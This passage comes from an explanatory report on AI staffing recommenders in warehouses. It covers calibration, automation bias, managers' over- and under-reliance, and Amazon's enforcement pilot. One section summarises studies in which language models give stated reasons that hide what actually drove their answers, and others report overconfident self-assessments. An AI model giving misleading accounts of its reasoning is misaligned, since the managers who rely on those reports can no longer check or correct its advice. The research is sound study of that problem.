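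A staffing recommender has the same problem. If the hidden system and the manager both choose to move two people, the log records the result of that choice, but if they disagree, it records only the result of the manager's choice. The manager's actions can also make a good forecast look bad. Suppose the system predicts that the buffer will be full at 2:40, and the manager, who has noticed the same trend, moves two people at 2:15. The buffer never fills, so the log records a false alarm.

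Nor does shadow mode show how managers will respond to the advice, since none of them has seen it.

### The manager's own look at the floor

The manager can walk to the station or ask the people there, and learn things that no automated check can detect. It helps to know what to look for. In the packing example, a full buffer limits the 30 packers to 180 parcels an hour each instead of 200, so about three of them should be waiting at any time. If nobody is waiting, the packers may have no spare capacity, although some people slow down rather than stop when the buffer is full.

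A look at the floor is also limited to one place at one moment, and it can't show the trucks that will arrive in an hour. A manager dealing with a breakdown at the other end of the building may not have time for it. Cameras can replace part of the walk. NVIDIA documents a warehouse video agent that reports how many people were in a camera's view at a given time and can show a snapshot. This could confirm a staffing count, but a headcount doesn't show who is tired or which printer is slow.

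### What a recommendation must show

A manager who has only a minute needs a recommendation that can be checked in a minute. This one uses the packing example.

| What to show | Example, at 2:06 | What the manager can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Data and their age | 30 packers and 20 sorters at 2:04; packing rate of 200 an hour is last month's average | Compare the counts with the floor and notice the old rate |
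| Predicted effect | Output rises from 5,400 to 5,670 parcels an hour | Decide whether the gain is worth the disruption |
| Uncertainty | Gain of 150 to 270, depending on how fast the worker sorts | Pick someone who has sorted recently |
| Rejected alternative | Moving two packers gives 5,600, because packing becomes the bottleneck | Avoid "improving" the advice by sending an extra person |
| What would make it wrong | Packers cannot exceed about 186 parcels an hour | Look for idle packers, or ask about equipment trouble |

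The last row is the most useful because it turns a general duty to be careful into one question that someone on the warehouse floor can answer.

### Reasons a manager can verify

An explanation can sound sensible without giving the manager anything to check. "Afternoon volume is straining sorting, so rebalancing labor will restore flow" would fit almost any afternoon, whereas the manager can confirm "The buffer in front of sorting has been full since 1:50" by looking. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely help a person and an AI perform better together than either does alone, but that they can when they help the person verify the advice. A later section covers the experiments on how explanations change people's reliance.

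A language model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a suggested answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. The 12 models acknowledged the hint's influence in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of these cases, depending on the model. Earlier research had found rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

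A keyword search in Young's study found acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning traces (the text a model writes before its answer) but in only about 28.6 percent of the answers. A manager would normally read only the answer. So if the manager asks, "Shouldn't we move two people to sorting?", the model might recommend the move because of the question but cite the queue as its reason.

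These percentages depend on how cases are classified. Young notes that three methods gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases. Researchers also disagree about whether leaving out an influence makes an explanation unfaithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites work suggesting that a model may do so because it has limited room to reason, so the omission alone doesn't show that the explanation is unfaithful.

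Showing managers the full reasoning wouldn't solve the problem. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step in a model's mathematical reasoning changed the chance of reaching its final answer. In one solution, two steps looked like similar self-checks, but one made no difference and the other raised the chance from about 52 to 94 percent. Other language models were poor at identifying the important steps from the text, and a manager in the middle of a shift is unlikely to do better.

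However, there is evidence that a model's explanations carry real information about how it decides. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), some models predicted how others would answer a slightly changed question. Seeing the other model's explanation of its original answer eliminated 11 to 37 percent of the prediction errors, depending on which model gave the explanation. But about 5 to 15 percent of the explanations misled every predictor. The questions had two possible answers and covered subjects such as health and employee turnover, so these rates may not hold for staffing advice.

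It is also risky to ask the language model what would make its advice wrong. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, 2026) asked ten older open models to edit a text slightly so that their own answer would reverse. Larger models succeeded more often. When the models first had to name the key evidence, their edits looked more like human reasoning but reversed the answer less often. For a staffing move, conventional software can calculate the point at which the advice would change, as it can with the 186 parcels an hour, and the language model only has to put it into words.

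A manager can judge a particular move without knowing how the model arrived at it. If the buffer is full, the packers have time to spare and the arithmetic is right, the move makes sense even if the model's explanation of its reasoning is wrong.

### Whether stated confidence means anything

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. Of all the recommendations marked 80 percent, 80 percent should turn out to be correct. A common measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error:

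ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Expected calibration error is calculated by grouping n answers by similar confidence, finding the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group m, and adding up the gaps, each weighted by the group's share of the answers, nₘ/n. Suppose a system gives 60 recommendations a confidence of 90 percent and gets 45 of them right, or 75 percent. It gives another 40 a confidence of 60 percent and gets 24 right, or 60 percent. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, and all of it comes from the recommendations with higher confidence.

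Language models tend to be overconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The models' stated confidence averaged 88 percent, but they were right 79 percent of the time. The gap was widest on hard questions, while on easy ones the models were often underconfident. In the hardest version of a task about predicting lifespans, average confidence was 34.2 percent and the true chance of being right was 9.6 percent.

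Scores for an agent's whole task can be much less accurate. Kaddour and colleagues had models review finished software repairs by agents built on the same model and estimate their chance of success. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73 percent, but only 35 percent of the repairs succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77 percent against an actual 22, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61 against 27. These models are no longer the newest, and software repair is very different from warehouse staffing. But *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes that most research on calibration covers single answers rather than an agent's success over a long task, so evidence closer to an agentic recommender is scarce.

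Some current models do better on operational forecasts. In the contact center tests, Siddiqui and Perera asked for ranges that should contain the simulated effect 80 percent of the time. The leading forecasters' ranges contained it 80 to 100 percent of the time, but those from Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash often contained it only 11 to 50 percent of the time. A company that switches to a cheaper model may get less well-calibrated forecasts without noticing, because the scores on the screen look the same.

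*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' scores can help rank cases but can't be used as probabilities until someone recalibrates them. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, even the ranking was weak. Given one successful and one failed repair, an ordinary review would rate the successful one higher only 51 to 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

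A company recalibrates scores by replacing each one with the success rate of past recommendations that had the same score. To do this, it must know which recommendations were right. For staffing moves, that is hard to know without randomized tests after launch (described in a later section).

### Sending doubtful cases to people

If scores are reliable enough, a company can use them to decide which cases people should see. NVIDIA's warehouse software does this for shipping papers and invoices, though not for staffing advice. A small model extracts the data from each document. For high-value or low-confidence documents, a larger language model judges whether the result is consistent, accurate and complete. The software then accepts the document automatically, sends it for quick review, sends it to an expert or rejects it for reprocessing. Corrections go back into the system and help adjust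 the thresholds.

NVIDIA's description gives no error rates for the four routes, so it isn't clear how many bad documents the system accepts. The method suits documents because a reviewer can check the extracted total against the invoice, and most documents can wait an hour for an expert. A staffing recommendation may be useless after ten minutes, and nobody can look up the correct answer afterwards. A warehouse that copied the four routes would therefore have much less reason to trust the system's choice among them.

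### When review pays

Review is worth its cost when

chance of error × share of errors caught × cost of an error > cost of review

Suppose 5 percent of recommendations are wrong, a manager who reviews them catches half of the wrong ones, and each mistake costs $400. Each review then saves 0.05 × 0.5 × $400 = $10 on average. A three-minute review by a manager paid $40 an hour costs $2, so it is worth doing. If a mistake costs only $40, a review saves $1 on average and is not worth doing. Review breaks even when a mistake costs $80.

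The cost of review should include delays and mistaken refusals as well as wages. During three minutes of checking, a queue that grows by 200 parcels an hour gains 10 parcels. If 95 percent of recommendations are correct and managers refuse 4 percent of those, losing $50 each time, the refusals add an average of 0.95 × 0.04 × $50 = $1.90 per review and nearly double its cost.

The rule fails when the chance of error comes from a badly calibrated score. Suppose a move has $150 at stake and the system puts the chance of error at 1 percent. Review appears to save 75 cents, so the software skips it. If the true chance is 10 percent, review would have saved $7.50. Such mistakes are most likely to go unseen when the system gives a wrong recommendation a high chance of success. Across the models and methods that Kaddour and colleagues tested, 62 percent of the predictions for failed repairs put the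 chance of success at 70 percent or higher, so a rule that accepted every repair with such a score would have let most of the failures through.

It also fails when the harm falls on someone outside the calculation. If the $40 mistake also causes the worker who moves to lose $100, perhaps through a missed bonus or a strained back, review saves 0.05 × 0.5 × $140 = $3.50, which is more than it costs. But $2.50 of that saving goes to the worker, so an employer that counts only its own losses will still skip the review.

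## Why managers accept wrong recommendations

A manager can make two kinds of mistake with a recommender. In an error of commission, the manager acts on wrong advice, such as a recommendation to move a packer to sorting when a faulty printer has already slowed packing. In an error of omission, the manager misses a problem because the system did not flag it. If a conveyor sensor fails and the screen shows no alert, parcels can pile up before anyone who relies on the screen notices.

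Both errors come from what researchers call automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's advice, or the absence of an alert, replace one's own search for evidence. Over-reliance here has the narrower meaning of following a wrong recommendation. No public study appears to measure over-reliance among warehouse managers. The evidence comes from studies of students, pilots, recruiters, doctors and online participants, so it can suggest why managers follow bad advice but not how often they do.

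### Both errors in a flight simulator

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on both errors. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a waypoint.

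Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the instruments were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 percent), compared with 0.18 (3 percent) for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65 percent of the time, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one student never followed a wrong instruction, and 23 percent followed all six.

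Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. The table gives the average number of correct responses.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events where it was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

At these response rates, the two groups of students would have tied if the aid had failed on about 20 events instead of 12. Similarly, a warehouse could gain from a recommender even if its managers follow most of the bad advice, and the problem would not show up in its total output.

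BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 percent, but the researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias.

The students in Skitka's study followed the aid when it was wrong, even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average, they thought it gave correct instructions 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent, so blind faith does not explain the results.

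Managers who accept a wrong recommendation may not have checked the evidence, or they may have checked it and believed the system anyway. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* calls the first weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. A manager who follows a recommendation to move a packer without looking at the packing stations shows the weak form. A manager who sees that every packer is working at full capacity, but still follows the recommendation, shows the strong form. A better display of the evidence might help the first manager but would do little for the second.

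It may be hard to find out afterwards why a manager accepted a wrong recommendation. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots later described their decisions, they tended to remember seeing confirming signals that had never appeared. A manager may likewise sincerely but wrongly remember checking the floor.

### Busy managers and rare errors

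Checking a recommendation takes attention that managers also need for other work. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the existing experiments and concluded that people monitor automation poorly when manual tasks compete for their attention. They found this in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not correct it. A warehouse manager who is clearing a jam when a staffing recommendation arrives is in much the same position as participants who had a competing manual task.

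A good track record makes checking seem pointless. If 2 percent of recommendations are wrong and a manager gets 20 in a shift, a wrong one arrives about once every two and a half shifts. A manager who checks every recommendation will find no error in 98 percent of them.

Managers also take false comfort from short track records. A system that is wrong 5 percent of the time still has about a 21 percent chance of getting 30 recommendations in a row right. For staffing moves, managers often can't tell which recommendations were right.

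However, one large experiment found little effect from early impressions. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 participants checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. The AI got the first three tables right for some participants and made errors in all three for others. This made no meaningful difference to how well participants did later. Three tables are a much shorter record than months of daily use, so the result does not rule out managers relaxing over time.

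Participants' existing attitudes toward AI were the strongest predictor of their performance. Those who favored automation caught fewer errors and accepted more wrong figures than those who were skeptical. A warehouse that chooses the managers most enthusiastic about AI to pilot a recommender may therefore choose the ones least likely to notice its mistakes.

Fluent wording probably makes managers more likely to accept wrong recommendations, though neither of these experiments isolates its effect. When a colleague is unsure about moving a packer, the manager can usually hear the doubt. A language model can write an equally confident paragraph whether or not it has mixed up the two work rates.

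### Better advice and less effort

If people check less as a system improves, a better system could in principle lead to worse decisions. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a simple model in which people can either follow the machine's advice without effort or work to find the right answer. They do the work only when the advice leaves enough doubt.

Suppose a right decision earns 1 point, and checking a recommendation deducts 0.2 points but always reveals the right answer. Checking then earns 0.8 points. If the system is right 75 percent of the time, following it without checking earns 0.75 points on average, so people check and every decision is right. If the system is right 85 percent of the time, following it earns 0.85 points on average, so it is sensible from people's point of view to stop checking. They do, and 15 percent of decisions are wrong. This result assumes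 that checking is perfect, but a manager who looks at the floor may not find the right answer.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each judged 44 job applications solely on whether the candidate's math ability was above a threshold. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's math, so each had a right answer. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75 percent of the time, right about 85 percent of the time, or nearly perfect. Recruiters who had an AI knew how accurate it was. The main results cover the last 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

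Recruiters followed about 74 percent of the recommendations from an AI with 85 percent accuracy and about 53 percent of those from an AI with 75 percent accuracy. Recruiters without AI spent 20 seconds on each application. Those with the less accurate AI spent about 10 seconds more, while those with the more accurate AI spent no extra time, so recruiters put in less effort when they had better advice.

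The evidence that recruiters with the stronger AI also made worse decisions is much weaker. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's regressions that recruiters were right 75.4 percent of the time with the weaker AI, 74.4 percent with the stronger one and 72.3 percent with none. The one-point gap between the AI groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The weaker AI's advantage was borderline significant only on a ten-point score that also counted how confident the recruiters were.

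Collins also points out that recruiters with the stronger AI would have scored 85 percent if they had always followed it. They lost more by rejecting right recommendations than they gained by catching wrong ones. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. One group was also told that its AI had performed "very well" and the other just "well", so the wording may have mattered more than the percentages.

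His remedy is to take people out of simple prediction tasks. That makes sense for guessing math scores from a résumé, where the recruiter knows nothing that the software doesn't. It is less convincing for a staffing move, since the manager may know about the broken printer or a worker's recent injury.

### Results across many experiments

Collins's comparison holds more widely. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 100 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

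Most of those experiments predate generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 newer papers, all on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of that work.

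Neither analysis measures over-reliance directly, because their averages combine losses from following wrong advice with losses from rejecting right advice. When the AI is better than the person, much of the loss probably comes from rejecting right advice, as it did for Dell'Acqua's recruiters. Still, the newer results give no reason to think generative AI has solved the problem of combining human and machine judgment.

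### Who gets the blame

A manager may suspect that a recommendation is wrong and follow it anyway, because a failed override looks worse than a failed recommendation. Let p be the manager's estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong. For a manager who wants to avoid blame, overriding makes sense only if

p × blame for following wrong advice > (1 − p) × blame for overriding right advice

Suppose managers are blamed three times as much for overriding right advice as for accepting wrong advice. A manager who wants to minimize blame will then override the software only if more than 75 percent sure that it is wrong, so one who is 70 percent sure will still do what it recommends. In 2019, executives at Kent told managers to rely on AutoFlow unless they saw something go wrong, which put the burden of proof on anyone who overrode it. There is no public data on how the managers there weighed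 the risk.

Telling people that they are responsible doesn't seem to stop them from accepting wrong recommendations. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would have to account for their performance, which had no significant effect. BrainFacts describes a hiring study in which reminding users that the final decision was theirs did not help either. The pilots in Mosier's study who felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in an analysis after the experiment. Careful people may simply feel more accountable, in which case trying to make others feel that way would achieve little.

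*Bias in the Loop* found that a bonus for accuracy had no meaningful effect, but the design of the task did. Participants who had to type in the correct figure whenever they flagged one as wrong made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag it. Many employers would want managers to explain why they refuse a recommendation. If refusing requires a form and accepting takes one click, managers may also accept more wrong recommendations.

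### Amazon's outdated wiki

Amazon has publicly attributed one failure, in software engineering rather than in a warehouse, to an employee who followed an agent's bad advice. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the company's retail website had four severe incidents in one week, including a six-hour outage that stopped customers from checking out. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that its cause was "an engineer following inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal ...".

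Other accounts suggest a wider problem. According to the Financial Times, an internal Amazon document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss it. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, acknowledged that the company had not fully established safeguards for generative AI and planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI and said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code.

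By Amazon's account, this was an error of commission with a human in the loop. Amazon does not give the details that would explain the error, such as whether the engineer saw the wiki page, whether the page was dated and how long the engineer had to decide. The word "inferred" suggests that the page may not have stated the advice explicitly, in which case even a link to it might not have exposed the mistake.

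If a warehouse agent follows written procedures, and staff replace a conveyor without updating the procedure for it, the agent will keep recommending the old fix. A technician who knows the new conveyor would notice the mistake, but a manager who knows the conveyor only through the agent might not.

### What a manager loses by not reading the floor

Checking a recommendation is a skill, and people may lose it if they stop practicing. Some recent evidence for this comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports on four centers in Poland that began using AI in late 2021 to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In the three months before this, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one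 in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without AI.

The drop of six percentage points fits the idea that experienced doctors had come to depend on the AI, but the study can't prove it because it compares two periods, and other things changed between them. The total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or more rushed. The patients may also have differed in ways the researchers did not record. Data from nineteen doctors over three months is also weak evidence of whether the effect lasts.

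A warehouse manager could lose something similar. After a year of looking at a screen, a manager may no longer know how many packers normally wait for work, and so could see the evidence without recognizing it. New managers may never learn what is normal. The loss would matter most when the system goes down in the busy season and someone has to run the building without it.

Following recommendations could also affect software that learns from managers' past decisions, as Amazon's staffing programs did. If managers mostly follow such a program, later records will contain mainly the program's own choices, leaving fewer independent decisions for it to learn from or be compared with.

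No one has measured any of this in warehouses, and there is little useful evidence in the broader research. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their 2026 estimates don't establish how working with AI affects learning or skill retention.

### Remedies and their cost in time

The evidence on explanations is mixed. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people gained more from AI that explained its answers (p = 0.002). The researchers treat this result as exploratory because the experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways.

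Managers' decisions can also improve on average while over-reliance increases. Suppose a system is right 90 percent of the time, and managers accept 70 percent of its right recommendations and 40 percent of its wrong ones. If rejecting a right recommendation always leads to a bad decision and rejecting a wrong one always leads to a good decision, managers decide well 69 percent of the time. Now suppose the system adds explanations that make every recommendation more persuasive, and managers accept 80 percent of the right ones and 60 percent of the wrong ones. They now decide well 76 percent of the time, but they also follow 50 percent more wrong recommendations.

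Breaking the advice into parts may be safer than making it more persuasive. In the hiring research that BrainFacts describes, showing ratings on several factors instead of a single overall score helped. For a staffing move, the factors would be the two work rates and the state of the buffer.

Making people think before they see or accept the advice has better support. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three ways to do this with 199 online participants, who had to make their own choice first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or ask to see it. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance significantly more than explanations did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard. The task was choosing healthier ingredients for meals, without the interruptions of warehouse work.

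Deciding before seeing the system's recommendation takes a warehouse manager extra time. A system that refreshes its advice every 15 minutes, as AutoFlow did, produces 32 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, so one extra minute for each would add 32 minutes. Asking the manager to decide first on a random one in eight would add four minutes and still give regular practice, though Buçinca and colleagues did not test such a schedule.

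General warnings take almost no time and seem to achieve little. The students in Skitka's experiment knew that the instruments were reliable and the aid was not, but they still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions. A specific question, such as "Are any packers waiting?", might work better, but it would need its own test.

Researchers disagree about whether training helps against automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that training, design and procedures can all reduce it, citing cases from Tesla, Boeing and Airbus, and military air defense. Parasuraman and Manzey had concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. One of Skitka's later experiments, with crews of two, suggests a partial answer. Having a second crew member did not help, but teaching participants about automation bias reduced errors of commission,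 though not errors of omission. This makes sense because seeing a recommendation can remind a trained manager to check it, but there is no such reminder when an alert is missing.

Turning the recommender off at regular intervals might deal with omissions better, since managers would then have to look for problems unprompted. Managers could take turns so that only one area of the building runs without it at a time. None of the experiments above measured the effect of such rotation, but it would probably reduce output very little. Even if a live system matched the 2.4 percent gain in Amazon's more favorable simulation, turning it off for one hour in 40 would lower output by only about 0.06 percent.

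Another option is to give the manager and the software different jobs. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people and AI did better together when they divided the work than when they did not (p = 0.031 for the comparison with the better of the two alone). This finding is also exploratory, but dividing the work suits a warehouse. The software could forecast the queues and do the arithmetic, and the manager could report conditions at the stations before the software recommends a move. The manager would then supply evidence the software lacks, instead of approving a conclusion it has already reached.

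## Why managers override recommendations, and what happens when they may not

Managers sometimes reject correct recommendations, a mistake known as under-reliance. An override, meaning a manager's decision to reject or change a recommendation, can therefore correct an error or create one. The most detailed public account of managers refusing staffing advice comes from Amazon documents and messages that Business Insider obtained in 2026. These records cover only part of what happened, and Amazon disputes Business Insider's conclusions.

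### Amazon's staffing pilot

On June 18, 2026, Business Insider reported that Amazon was testing a program called Full Facility Load Balancing. According to a newsletter summary, Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026), the program recalculates staffing about every three minutes and flags workers to move from overstaffed areas to busier ones. The pilot covered Container Build, the job of loading packages into outbound carts. Amazon aimed to bring the program to all its robotics-equipped fulfillment centers in North America within the year.

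Amazon's documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labor hours and $193 million a year. That is about $28 per hour saved, so the dollar estimate may simply be the number of hours multiplied by the hourly cost of labor. Moving a worker saves money only if Amazon then schedules fewer hours or ships more with the same number.

A second Business Insider report, on July 16, described how managers resisted. A long retelling by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), names two related systems: DOPLERS, which calculates staffing plans, and Right Link Station, which automatically records when support staff check in. None of the published accounts calls these systems agentic or links them to Project Eluna. But a manager who receives a staffing recommendation faces much the same decision whether a language model or a conventional program produced it.

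The systems began as aids for managers. Some managers ignored the recommendations, found ways around them or asked engineers to turn the automated controls off. In an internal document, Amazon concluded that giving managers good recommendations was necessary but not enough, because manual changes and old habits would undermine even the best models. Amazon responded with enforcement, a software setting that applies a recommendation or blocks the manager from departing from it.

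Amazon planned to tighten control in stages, first tracking when managers departed from the software's advice and then limiting how far they could depart from it. Newmoney's Greek-language *Amazon* also describes the tracking. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) quotes one planning document: "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026."

Amazon's measures of success for 2026 included fewer manual staffing interventions by managers. That number would fall if the recommendations improved, but also if managers gave up challenging them or the software no longer allowed overrides. An override that gets a late truck loaded on time counts against the target as much as a mistaken one.

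### What the managers objected to

Shortly after Amazon first tested enforcement, a warehouse manager asked on Slack, the company's messaging system, for it to be turned off immediately and promised to explain later. Within minutes, a product manager replied that the team would turn it off for now. Other managers asked for the leaders of each building to have their own off switch. This suggests that they didn't have one, and that a manager who saw enforcement going wrong had to ask the product team to turn it off.

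Several managers complained that the software overreacted to brief dips in package volume. HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, a Spanish account, adds that the work could return within minutes. Suppose 20 people each sort 270 parcels an hour, and a jam upstream cuts arrivals by a tenth. Three minutes later, the software calculates that 18 sorters are enough and recommends moving the other two to a station five minutes away. The jam clears after eight minutes, just as they arrive. Even if they turn around at once, sorting is two people short for five minutes and falls 45 parcels behind.

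If a worker needs t minutes to walk each way and has to be back when volume recovers, a dip with D minutes left allows

useful work elsewhere = D − 2t

When the walk takes five minutes, the move is worthwhile only if the dip lasts more than another ten minutes. The software's data show that arrivals have fallen, but the manager standing beside the jam may know better when they will recover.

Other managers wrote that the software took people away from urgent work or stopped them from reassigning idle workers. Workers also could not receive new tasks while separate systems synchronized their records. One manager reported that the automated moves caused packages to circulate through the building instead of being processed the first time, and wanted the system off until someone fixed it. Another asked whether the software took into account that Henry, who is six foot three and weighs 250 pounds,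 is much better at "chasing" than Henrietta, who is 67, under five feet tall and under 100 pounds.

Better software could deal with many of these complaints. Amazon hasn't published how the programs calculate a move, so the causes in this table are inferences from what the managers wrote.

| Complaint | Likely cause | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|
| Staff cuts after a brief dip | The software treats a pause as a lasting change | Recommend a move only if the dip should outlast the walk there and back |
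| People pulled from urgent work | The software's goal leaves out deadlines | Set a minimum staffing level and give more weight to parcels that leave soon |
| No allowance for individual ability | Everyone in a role has the same assumed rate | Use each worker's recent rate at that station |
| Idle workers during synchronization | Two systems disagree about where a worker is | Update both records before releasing the worker |

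These fixes would give managers fewer errors to correct, but they could not supply information nobody has entered, such as how long a jam will take to clear.

The message about Henry and Henrietta also shows that a manager's knowledge of the workers can be unreliable. The manager compared their age and size, not how many packages each handles. If Henrietta's record shows that she is as fast as Henry, the manager would be wrong to override the software for treating them alike.

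### Spare workers and hidden hours

Some managers wanted to keep more people in their own areas than the software recommended. According to IT之家, they wanted to protect their area's productivity or believed the work needed more people. Amazon acknowledged in internal documents that some warehouses assigned too many people, hid hours by editing time records, and used loopholes to get around the rules.

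Hidden hours make the software's advice worse. Suppose 31 packers each handle 200 parcels an hour, but the manager records one of them as doing another job. The records show 30 people handling 6,200 parcels an hour, or about 207 each. The software therefore overestimates how fast packers work and recommends too few of them next time, which gives the manager another reason to hide someone. Right Link Station might make this harder, since a support role would be an obvious place to record the extra person.

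Amazon took the managers' behavior as evidence that advice alone does not change what people do, rather than that the software had limits. The published accounts don't support either reading very well, because they don't give the number of recommendations, the share that managers overrode or what happened afterwards. Readers therefore can't tell whether the overrides were good decisions.

### Amazon's reply

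Amazon told Business Insider that the premise of the July report was wrong. The company said it was testing the technology at a small number of US warehouses to help managers adjust staffing as package volume changes, and that managers still made the final decisions. A spokesperson said that managers plan staffing from years of experience with shopping patterns, but that actual conditions always vary.

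Amazon also disputed the evidence, saying that some of the quoted views came from an early planning document that recorded isolated observations during the pilot, and that the problems were neither widespread nor persistent. It said the Slack channel contained only a handful of managers and existed to collect feedback. It called the savings figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models, not from measured productivity. It also said its plans for a wider launch could change. *Менеджеры Amazon умоляли Безоса отключить ИИ на складах компании*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency УНИАН, adds Amazon's statement that the current software differs substantially from the early test versions.

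Much of this is consistent with the leaked messages. A pilot is supposed to expose faults, and managers who have problems are more likely than others to use a feedback channel. The product team also turned enforcement off when a manager asked. But Amazon's statement that managers decide is about current practice, and the planning documents set out what the company intended to achieve by the end of 2026. None of the accounts reports that Amazon has abandoned that goal. The company does not appear to have announced since then whether it has gone ahead with hard enforcement.

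### Algorithm aversion

One possible cause of under-reliance is algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it does better than people. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term in *Algorithm Aversion*. In some of its five experiments, participants used application data to predict how well business students would do, then chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person.

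A staffing recommender can provoke this reaction many times a day. A manager will probably remember sending two people across the building unnecessarily, but nobody notices when a recommendation prevents a queue.

The same three researchers found that a little control makes people much more willing to use an imperfect model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), they asked participants to predict students' percentile scores on a standardized test. When participants could not change the model's forecasts, 32 percent chose the model over their own judgment. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentile points, 76 percent chose it. In another of the experiments, participants were about as willing to use the model when they could change forecasts by only 2 points as when they could change them by 10. Participants who could make adjustments also forecast better, because more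 of them used the model.

For a warehouse, this suggests letting the software decide that one packer should go to sorting while the manager chooses which one, which would also let the manager consider injuries and training. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement on managers, though, and the participants in the experiments could choose not to use the model at all, which a manager under hard enforcement can't do. If that manager dislikes the system, it is more likely to show up in edited time records than in a low adoption rate.

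In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people gave more weight to the same numerical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Experienced forecasters, however, gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Warehouse managers are probably closer to the experienced forecasters, since they judge staffing for a living.

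Algorithm aversion also doesn't fully explain the Amazon case. The managers complained about particular faults, such as the software's reaction to brief dips. If the software still had those faults, it was reasonable for managers to refuse its advice in those situations, and fixing the software would do more good than persuading them to trust it.

### What happened when people departed from the advice

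The best evidence from inside warehouses concerns packers rather than managers. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studied Alibaba warehouses where software tells packers which box to use. Packers departed from the instructions for 5.8 percent of packages, and these departures increased packing time. The paper reports that packers sometimes used information the software lacked to find a better solution. In other cases they preferred not to follow the instruction or found it hard to carry out, since fitting every item into the smallest possible box can take several attempts.

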